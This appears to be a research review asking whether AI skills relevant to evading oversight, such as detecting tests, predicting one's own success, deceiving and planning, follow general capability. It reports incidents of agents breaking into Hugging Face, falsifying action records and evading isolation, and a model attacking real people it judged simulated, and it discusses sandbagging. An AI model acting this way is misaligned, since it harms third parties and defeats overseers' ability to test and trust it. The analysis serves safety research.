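Neither result is good evidence that stronger models know themselves less well. Li, Xu and colleagues scored meta-monitoring only on problems the model had solved. Stronger models solve harder problems, and listing the right conditions may also be harder for those problems. On the self-image measure, inconsistent answers about a favourite flavour don't show poor self-knowledge if the model has no favourite.

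Models did best on the more factual questions. The average model scored about 81% on questions about what an AI can and cannot do, where guessing gives 50%. Li, Xu and colleagues suspect that this high score comes from safety training and from standing instructions to deny having human experiences. The average score for recognising their own writing was between 61% and 73%, where guessing also gives 50%. Models with higher overall scores tended to recognise their own writing better, but there is little other evidence on whether this skill follows general ability.

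### Predicting one's own success

Early results on self-prediction were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models' confidence was less well calibrated on them.

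A model can judge an answer it has already written by looking for errors in it, so this may take less self-knowledge than judging beforehand whether it can do a task. A system deciding whether to act against its overseers would need to judge beforehand. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this ability in three experiments.

In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks and separately attempted them. Every model was overconfident. To measure whether models could tell easier tasks from harder ones, Barkan and colleagues used the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a task it will solve than to one it will fail. Most models beat the 0.5 expected from guessing. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than less capable ones. AUC rose with general capability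 only among Claude models, and most of them still had a lower AUC than several Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, earning $1 for each accepted task it solved and losing $1 for each it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learnt to make much more money, mainly by becoming more cautious and declining more offers. They barely improved at predicting which tasks they would solve. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, so their bad decisions came from inaccurate estimates.

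In the third experiment, models worked on about 500 longer software tasks and estimated their chances of success again after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, was the only one to become much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than those that didn't. The first two experiments couldn't test this because the researchers had to switch such reasoning off to prevent models from solving the task before estimating their chances.

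Overconfidence would interfere with some kinds of deception. Suppose a model tries to hide its ability by scoring exactly 50 out of 100 on a test. It predicts that it can solve 80 of the questions, but it can solve only 60 of those. It deliberately fails 30 of the 80 and tries its best on the other 50, of which it solves about 38. Its score is about 12 points below its target, and Barkan and colleagues argue that people could probably detect errors of this kind.

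In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict whether they would find a question difficult, whether they would refuse to answer it, and what associations they would produce. Models did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better.

Training can improve a model's self-knowledge, but only narrowly. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models' predictions were worse when the behaviour involved a long response, and the models had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. They also did not consistently improve on the tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset that least resembled the training.

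These results make self-prediction the clearest exception to the single-ability view so far. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because each model has to predict its own failures, and a strong model's failures are fewer and may be harder to foresee. The newest models tested date from 2025, and the improvement among Claude models may have continued since.

### Whether larger models are better at detecting tests

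Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, increases with model size. Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, which researchers use to detect the distinction in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. They give the model pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and calculate the average difference in the activity the two produce. They then score new prompts by how far their activity lies in the direction of that difference. If the scores separate tests from real use, the model represents the distinction, although it may not use it.

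Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that awareness of being tested follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to model size raised to a fixed power. If this held, a developer could predict how well a future model would detect tests. But Qwen models did not follow the trend. The researchers had left them out of the main analysis because they suspected that the models had seen test data during training.

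Manek (2026) points out in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* that the earlier study included only one or two sizes from most model families. Manek probed 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The Qwen AUCs, from smallest to largest model, were 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75 and 0.73, with no clear trend. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Manek ran two checks for whether the models had memorised the test questions and found no sign that they had.

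The third study, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, is the largest, with 37 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also probed Gemma 2 models, on prompts from the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and found the opposite trend to Manek's:

| Gemma 2 model | Manek | Nayan and colleagues, base | Nayan and colleagues, instruction-tuned |
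|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 9 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Probe results evidently depend on small choices of method. All three studies scored each model by its best layer (a stage of processing inside the network). In the models Nayan and colleagues probed, the best layer's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, but the average over all layers was close to 0.5 for most models. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the score, and larger models usually have more layers to pick from, which could create a trend with size where none exists. The score also depends on the type of probe. A probe trained on the test's own prompts gave an AUC of 0.996 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, against 0.71 in the table.

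Nayan and colleagues also asked the models directly. They showed each model 500 conversations and asked whether each conversation was a test. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people.

The AUC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The largest models had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, which amounts to a difference of about 0.13. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, had a similar effect, raising the AUC by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason at length made no reliable difference.

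Much of this apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and tests could look casual, the best AUC fell to 0.62. The AUC for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51. The model correctly identified more than 90% of the tests that looked like benchmark questions, but almost none of the real requests that looked like them. A model like this would act as though it were not being tested when given a test written to resemble ordinary use.

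Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness, including direct questions, the format-controlled test and the probes. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at detecting tests changed their safety behaviour less when harmful requests were reframed, for example as hypotheticals (r = −0.79). Direct questioning was not significantly correlated with the format-controlled test (r = −0.18) or the probes (r = −0.11). They conclude that evaluation awareness is not a single trait.

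### How much noise could hide

Noise makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the 14 non-significant results need a closer look. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus random noise. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores. Noise spreads the scores out without making two measures vary together any more, which gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

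If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.70 appears as 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.35. In a small sample, a correlation of 0.35 can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Nayan and colleagues probed the same ten Gemma models on two sets of prompts, and the correlation between the two sets of scores, 0.41, is a rough estimate of the probes' reliability. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, but a reliability near 0.5 or below is quite plausible.

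Even so, noise of this size can't explain the whole result. The comparisons used 32 to 36 models, and with that many a correlation must exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If every pair truly correlated at 0.70 and every reliability were 0.5, each pair would have about an even chance of reaching significance:

| Reliability of both measures | A true 0.70 appears as | Significant pairs expected out of 15 |
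|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | About 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | About 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | About 3 |

The pairs share measures, so the actual number of significant pairs could differ a good deal from these averages. But finding only one is hard to reconcile with strong true correlations unless the measures are very unreliable. Manek's data are also evidence against a strong correlation. Across the 11 models, the probe scores correlate at −0.09 with how accurately the models answered when asked directly. So a model can apparently represent the difference between tests and real use without being able to report it.

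That conclusion has little bearing on the general factor, because none of the six measures is a general benchmark score. Direct questioning could load heavily on the general factor even if probes did not load on it at all. The sample also includes only small models, which narrows the range of ability and so lowers correlations, and many of these models detected tests barely better than chance. If the skill mostly develops in larger models, as the third of Kearns's factors does, differences among small ones will be mostly noise.

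### Evaluation awareness in the most capable models

More capable models detect tests better. Earlier research measured an AUC of 0.76 for GPT-4.1 and 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the conversations that Nayan and colleagues used. Every open model in their study scored lower.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts of tests and real use. Some were chats and others were agent tasks. In each company's family, the newest model had the highest AUC:

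| Developer | AUC, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Anthropic's figures run from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to Claude Opus 4.6, so they reflect size as well as release date.

Some of this success may again come from superficial clues. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones. A model that labelled every chat a test and every agent task real would have an AUC of about 0.60, well below what the models achieved. This imbalance also can't explain why newer models did better.

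Differences in method can also be as large as differences between models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, because using a fixed set lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. Among real transcripts, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

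Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. Anthropic has studied the second issue by measuring the share of test transcripts in which a model's internal activity suggests that awareness of a test affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

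These percentages don't show how well the models can tell tests from real use, because they come only from tests. A model that treated everything as a test could score highly without having learnt anything about its situation. What matters is how often it also suspects a test in real use. For a yes-or-no judgement,

AUC = (1 + share of tests suspected − share of real tasks suspected) / 2

If a model suspected it was being tested in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks, its AUC would be 0.90. If it suspected this in 80% of real tasks instead of 10%, its AUC would be 0.55.

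Models sometimes mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a software supply chain attack on real people during a security test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The people had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded that the people were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

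A model can be highly suspicious of tests and still misjudge whether it is being tested, or judge correctly when asked but fail to act accordingly. A system trying to deceive its overseers would reveal itself if it mistook a test for real use. The opposite mistake would be less dangerous to it, because it would mainly miss opportunities.

### How much this premise depends on general ability

A model's ability to detect tests probably depends moderately or fairly strongly on the general factor. The strongest evidence is that newer models at three companies detect tests better than older ones, and that leading models beat small open ones on the same conversations. The weak trends among small models and the effect of instruction tuning count against a very high loading. A loading of about 0.6 seems a reasonable guess and is close to the figure for the situational group in AwarenessBench, but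 anything from 0.3 to 0.8 would fit the evidence.

If detecting tests has a loading of 0.6, a model two standard deviations above average in general ability would have about a 7% chance of being below average at it, compared with 0.3% for a skill with a loading of 0.81. General scores are therefore useful for predicting how well a model detects tests, but much less useful than they are for predicting another exam result.

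A model's ability to predict its own success probably has a lower loading on general capability, perhaps 0.3 or less. A model's knowledge of basic facts about itself seems to depend largely on what developers teach it, and leading models already have most of this knowledge.

The best way to improve these estimates would be to give several dozen models of widely varying ability ordinary benchmarks and two separate versions of each awareness test. The correlation between the two versions would give the test's reliability, which researchers could then use in the formula for noise to correct the test's correlation with general ability. The tests would have to include both evaluations and real use, including real requests that look like benchmark questions.

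When asked, leading models can already tell tests from real use much better than chance, so a moderate loading does not make the premise unlikely for today's best models. It is less certain whether they can reliably recognise real opportunities and judge which ones they could exploit. A plan that needs both could fail because of poor self-prediction, even when the model has correctly worked out that nobody is testing it.

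## Whether social and strategic skills follow general capability

The other two capability premises require a system to understand the people who judge it and to plan against them. Researchers test these abilities through narrower skills: working out what someone else believes, persuading, negotiating, bluffing, and choosing moves against an opponent. Stronger models tend to do better at most of these, but training a model to reason at length may help more than making it bigger. A model that is good at deceiving others can still be bad at detecting deception.

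### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

A benchmark's total score mixes many abilities together. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for separating them. It has 18 scales, each rating how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. One scale covers mind modelling, or reasoning about what other people believe, want and feel. Three cover metacognition: picking out relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking, and knowing what one does and doesn't know.

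GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings on a sample of them agreed well with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues suggest, for example, that the Sally–Anne test is level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. In this test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it.

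To measure a model's mind modelling, the researchers keep only questions that demand at least as much mind modelling as anything else. They calculate the share the model gets right at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions at that level if they demand no more of anything else.

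In principle, a group of 10ˡ people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer a question at level l. A level-4 question would therefore require a group of 10,000, yet most five-year-olds pass the Sally–Anne test. The mind-modelling levels are probably more useful for ranking questions than for judging how hard they are for people.

The ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only the ratings and how easy each question was to guess. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.75 for questions from benchmarks left out of training. Six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. This fits the idea that a few abilities matter most, but it could also mean that questions demanding in one way are usually demanding in others.

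Unlike factor scores, a model's ADeLe scores don't change when researchers add other models to the comparison. In an essay recommending the method, the ADeLe Team argue that factor analysis is a poor fit for AI because the population of models changes every few months. Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged profiles, though the team call these beliefs inconsistent. The two are compatible because skills can be perfectly correlated across models and still be very uneven within each one, as in the earlier example of mathematics, coding and counting.

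### Mind modelling goes with reasoning more than with size

The 15 models came from three families: OpenAI's, from the old Babbage to the reasoning model o1; Meta's Llama 3; and four small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The oldest models scored very low on every ability, and the newest generally scored highest. Between those extremes, the models' ranking depended on the ability. Large models did better on the knowledge scales, while reasoning models did better on logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and mind modelling.

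On mind modelling, ordinary models levelled off at around level 4, while some reasoning models still succeeded on questions above that level. Even a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters showed this improvement, though it answered only 56% of all the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. This suggests that mind modelling doesn't simply follow the overall score. In nearly every ability, the largest Llama and DeepSeek models were little better than the second-largest in their families.

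For the risk argument, the link with reasoning matters more than the link with size. If the same training improves both logical planning and the modelling of other minds, two of the three capability premises share a cause, and developers have strong commercial reasons to train models this way. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports that GPT-5 and o1 did better than standard models at interpreting users' intentions, as well as at logic and mathematics.

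The scale for knowing what one does and doesn't know followed a different pattern, with steep curves that varied little between models and abilities between about 3 and 4. A skill that varies little can't correlate strongly with anything once measurement noise is included. The scale rates how much a question demands this self-knowledge and doesn't test whether the model's stated confidence is accurate, so it is a less direct measure than the experiments of Barkan and colleagues.

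The mind-modelling results are based on much less data than the others. Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 suitable questions, compared with 3,785 for natural science, and they advise caution. Only 13 of the questions appear to be at the top level. If a model could answer half of all such questions, its score on a random 13 could easily be anywhere from 23% to 77%. The sources listed in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* also include no dedicated test of mind modelling and no game against other players.

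The method can also make abilities look more closely related than they are. A question rated 4 for both logic and mind modelling counts towards both abilities, so one wrong answer lowers both scores. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of 21 models' ADeLe scores, points out that a weakness in one ability can also lower the score for another. A model that is excellent at mathematics but knows almost no natural science might fail a question rated 4 for mathematics and 3 for natural science because of the science, and that failure would lower its mathematics score.

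The same analysis found that the best scores rose steadily over time in all ten groups of abilities, in most cases almost linearly, and that the leading models had passed level 5 in each. No question is rated above level 5, however, so scores beyond that are extrapolations. The analysis also covers no Claude models and no agent tasks. As with ordinary benchmarks, scores rising together over time are weak evidence of a common ability.

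### Working out what others believe

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. The classic test, as in the Sally–Anne story, is whether someone can recognize that another person holds a false belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of how language models' performance on this test varies, covers 41 open models and 192 short passages. In each passage, a character puts an object somewhere, and someone else moves it, either while the character watches or while the character is away. The passage ends just before naming the place where the character thinks the object is or goes to look for it. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the object's original and new locations.

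The models averaged 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move.

False-belief accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Size, the amount of training text and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variance between models, and only size had a significant effect. Size explained a similar share, 47%, of the variance in Kearns's dominant benchmark factor. If size were the only cause that false-belief accuracy and this factor shared, they would correlate at about √(0.44 × 0.47), or 0.45. Any other shared cause, such as better training data, would raise the correlation. The two percentages come from different sets of models, so 0.45 is a rough estimate.

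Earlier results showed less benefit from model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes EgoSocialArena, a 2024 test of social intelligence on which Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored about the same. The best model, o1-preview, led mainly because of its logical and mathematical reasoning, and every model was at least 11% behind people. These results needn't conflict with those of Trott and colleagues. A gain of eight points per tenfold increase in size would put the larger Llama only about 7.5 points ahead, and other differences between the two models could hide a lead that small. The lead of o1-preview also agrees with the ADeLe finding about reasoning models.

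Small changes of wording often cause models to fail false-belief tests that they pass in the standard form. Critics take this as a sign that models match familiar stories instead of reasoning about beliefs. Trott and colleagues found that models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage ended with what the character "thinks" than when it ended with where the character looks. But people showed the same bias, to a degree well within the range for models. Sensitivity to wording alone therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a theory of mind. The clearer difference was that people responded more strongly than any of the models to what the character had seen.

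These results may underestimate current systems. The largest open models in the main analysis had about 32 billion parameters, and they could not reason before answering. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 items covering 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. Performance was still very uneven, with persistent weaknesses in some kinds of task. Theory of mind may therefore be several skills that improve at different rates. If so, a single false-belief score is a poor measure of how well a model understands its judges.

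### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments need human participants, so they usually cover few models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) is an exception. It measured how far conversations with 19 models shifted the views of nearly 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues.

Larger models were more persuasive, but other changes had bigger effects. Further training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to persuade by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

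A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive without making it more generally capable. This counts against a very high loading for persuasion and fits Epoch's contingent world, in which skills improve because developers work on them. Larger models were also more persuasive, though, which suggests that persuasion is still related to general capability. Changing a volunteer's opinion about a policy is also easier than convincing an overseer who suspects that the model is lying.

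### Planning and playing against opponents

Planning seems to follow general capability more closely than social skills do. The PCA in which Epoch AI found Claudiness included Balrog, a collection of computer games that require exploration and planning over many moves. Balrog's weight on the first component was 0.27, close to the highest weight, which was 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

Balrog's weight of 0.27 on the first component can be converted to an approximate loading. The squared weights add up to one, and the 12 largest account for about 80% of that total. The smallest of those 12 weights is 0.19, so the remaining 20% requires at least six more benchmarks, for a total of at least 18. The first component captured about half the variance, so its eigenvalue is at least about 9 and Balrog's loading is at least 0.27 × √9, or about 0.8. Filling in missing scores from similar models may have raised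 this somewhat. Balrog's games also have no opponent who models the player and tries to mislead it.

Games between models test strategic skill against an opponent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes GTBench, a 2024 collection of ten games that included negotiation, a blind auction, a simple form of poker and the bluffing game liar's dice. Models failed at games with no chance or hidden information, such as Connect 4, but were competitive at games involving chance. Chance narrows the gap between good and bad players, so being competitive at liar's dice is weaker evidence of skill than winning at Connect 4. Training on code greatly improved strategic play, which fits Ruan and colleagues' finding that programming was important for predicting performance on agent tasks.

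In early 2026, Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle added Werewolf and poker tournaments to Game Arena, which rates many models and already included chess. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to one team and must avoid being identified by the others. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in both chess and Werewolf. If ten models had played and the two rankings were unrelated, the same two models would take the top two places in both only one time in 45. But these two are closely related models from one developer, so their joint success is closer to one observation than two. Agreement at the top is also weak evidence of how the other models' rankings compare.

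*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a larger competition, with 944 entries from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The four games were chosen to test different skills:

| Game | Players | Main skill | Did the rankings reflect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Predicting how an opponent will divide hidden troops between battlefields | Fairly well |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Building trust and anticipating betrayal | Fairly well |
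| Codenames | 4 | Giving clues that a partner will interpret correctly | Partly, but following the rules also mattered |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Lying about one's role and finding others who lie | Poorly |

The Secret Mafia rankings were unreliable because a few entries made many invalid moves. An agent could gain rating points without deceiving anyone because other players broke the rules. Such errors matter more in a game with many players. If each of an agent's five opponents had a 10% chance of making a serious error, at least one would do so in 41% of games.

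Teams also added memory, fixed procedures and other software to their models, and the best entries relied heavily on these additions. A team's engineering could therefore lift a weak model above a strong one. The ratings are useful for comparing the resulting agents, but comparing them with the Epoch Capabilities Index can't show whether strategic skill follows the general capability of the underlying models.

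### Deceiving and detecting deception

Hidden-role games test the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception, which play different roles in the risk argument. A system would need the first to mislead its overseers and the second to recognise when they are deceiving it, for example with a fake opportunity to misbehave. If both skills came from one general ability, the models that deceive best should also be the best at detecting deception.

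Early results suggested that models were better at lying than at detecting lies. *WOLF* (2025) reviews earlier studies of several games in which models lied but were poor at detecting lies. In one of these games, Hoodwinked, players had to find a killer among them. *Lies We Can See* (2026) adds that stronger models were better deceivers in that game, mainly because they argued more persuasively, not because they chose different actions. In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play a text version of *Among Us* and also found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

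*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) measured the skills separately in a small version of Mafia. Three players are left when they vote: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager. When the detective accuses the mafioso, the mafioso almost always accuses the detective back, so the villager has to decide which of them is lying.

Larger models had no consistent advantage, and models were often good in one role but not in another. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly most often, 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading models of the time, did worst at 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. Grok 3 Mini also did significantly better than Claude Opus 4.1, a more advanced reasoning model. The best detective was GPT-5 Mini, another small model.

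Detecting lies therefore seems to depend less on general capability than deceiving does. The evidence is limited, because we can infer little about the correlation across all models from the best and worst of a small group, and a small model isn't necessarily weak on ordinary benchmarks. If the difference is real, a system might be able to tell a convincing story and still fall for a trap. It would also be risky for developers to assume that their most capable model will be the best at catching another model's lies.

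Success at deceiving other models may not carry over to people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that Werewolf Arena, an earlier tournament, rated models only relative to one another. A mafioso facing a villager who votes at random will win half the time, however unconvincing its lies. Researchers need human players to find out whether a model could deceive a human overseer.

### Several skills at once in the Hugging Face break-in

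In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts the Open LLM Leaderboard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how they worked together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

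The agents coordinated and planned on a scale that no game between models has tested. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. This help let the group reach milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

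According to METR, the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any solution obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to falsify that record. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified passages.

But that belief about the scorer was wrong. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have obtained passing scores with a method they found within hours of setting up the message board. The agents had thought hard about the scorer, but their coordination and planning were more impressive here than their understanding of it.

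The incident shows that coordination, long-range planning and an interest in the scorer can occur together in current systems. One case isn't enough to measure how strongly they are correlated, because it could arise whether the skills are independent or always occur together. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would also have to count the models that have only one or two of the skills and those that have none.

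The number of agents doesn't solve this problem, because the 1,200 agents were copies of only a few models and so aren't 1,200 independent observations. Also, people investigated this case because the skills had combined to cause a serious incident. Groups of agents that could coordinate but not plan, or the reverse, would have attracted much less attention.

Working as a group may also have reduced the range of skills each agent needed, because one agent could organise the work while others studied the scorer or tried out ideas. In the non-compensatory formula, a specialist fails because of its weakest skill, but specialists with different strengths can cover for one another in a team. The three capability premises could then all be true of a group even if no single member satisfied all three.

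METR's account has limits. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The available data also did not cover a small part of the activity.

### The missing factor study

No known study has factor-analyzed tests of social and strategic skills together with a broad set of ordinary benchmarks, so any loadings for these skills are guesses from indirect evidence. A loading of about 0.75 seems reasonable for planning, because Balrog has a high loading and general scores predict agent performance accurately. For understanding other minds, 0.6 is a reasonable middle value, but anything from 0.3 to 0.8 would fit the evidence. The loading for detecting lies could be lower still.

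If planning and understanding other minds shared only the general factor, these guesses would imply a correlation of 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45, between them. The ADeLe results suggest that training in reasoning improves both, which could raise the correlation. A joint study would have to measure this extra correlation directly, because the risk argument depends on how strongly the skills correlate with each other as well as with benchmark scores.

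Such a study would need about 100 distinct models, without near-copies, covering a wide range of sizes, developers and training methods. With 100 models, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 runs from 0.46 to 0.71, much narrower than the 18 models in AwarenessBench allowed. Every model would take eight or more ordinary benchmarks and at least three different tests of each skill, since a single test can't separate a skill from the quirks of its format:

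| Skill | Possible tests | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Working out beliefs | False-belief stories, predicting a partner's choice, interpreting clues | Reword every item and include matching stories with true beliefs |
| Persuading and negotiating | Conversations with people, bargaining over money, winning over a sceptical judge | Give all models the same instructions |
| Deceiving | Hidden-role games, bluffing, keeping up a false story under questioning | Include human opponents |
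| Detecting deception | The opposite roles in the same games, judging recorded conversations | Score it separately from deceiving |
| Planning | Games without conversation, long tasks, hidden-information games | Record invalid moves separately from bad strategy |

All models should face the same fixed opponents, so that their ratings don't depend on which other models enter. *MINDGAMES* provides a first version, a frozen set of agents that made few errors. The models should also use the same supporting software, because otherwise the study would partly measure differences in that software. As with the awareness tests, each test needs two versions so that the study can correct for noise.

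Measuring persuasion would be the most expensive part. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 4,000 participants per model, so testing 100 models at that rate would take about 400,000 people. A cheaper design would test persuasion on perhaps 30 models chosen to cover the full range of ability, and use a factor model that allows for the other models' missing persuasion scores.

The researchers would then compare a single-factor model with a bifactor model that has group factors for social and strategic skills. If social and strategic tests correlated more strongly than their loadings on the general factor imply, treating the premises as linked only through that factor would underestimate how often both are true. They should repeat the comparison among language models released in the same year and among the strongest language models, accounting for range restriction.

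To test what causes the correlations, researchers could train copies of the same models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, as Huan and colleagues did, and then give them the social and strategic tests. If mind modelling, deception and planning all improved without direct training, this would be much stronger evidence for a shared ability than correlations among finished models. If only planning improved, a system could become a much better strategist while remaining poor at predicting its judges.

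## Whether risky behaviour in tests follows general capability

The general factor summarises what models can do, but the risk argument also depends on models having a motive to act against their overseers. If that inclination grew with general capability, it would be correlated with the skills. Researchers can't observe motives directly, but they can check whether more capable models are more likely to flatter users, help with harmful requests or resort to blackmail in fictional scenarios.

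### Safety benchmarks and a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance (78.3% for 27 base models). They used each model's position on this component as its capability score.

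They then calculated a rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety:

| Benchmark | A higher score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Is better at identifying what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Repeats fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
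| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups more equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Seeks less power and does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Is less likely to repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Knows less about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

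Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA follow capability as closely as another capability benchmark would. WMDP does too, since it is a test of dangerous knowledge with the score reversed. More capable models answer more of its questions correctly, but WMDP doesn't measure whether they would use that knowledge. A high ETHICS score is no evidence of good intentions either, because a system would also need to identify what its overseers consider wrong in order to deceive them.

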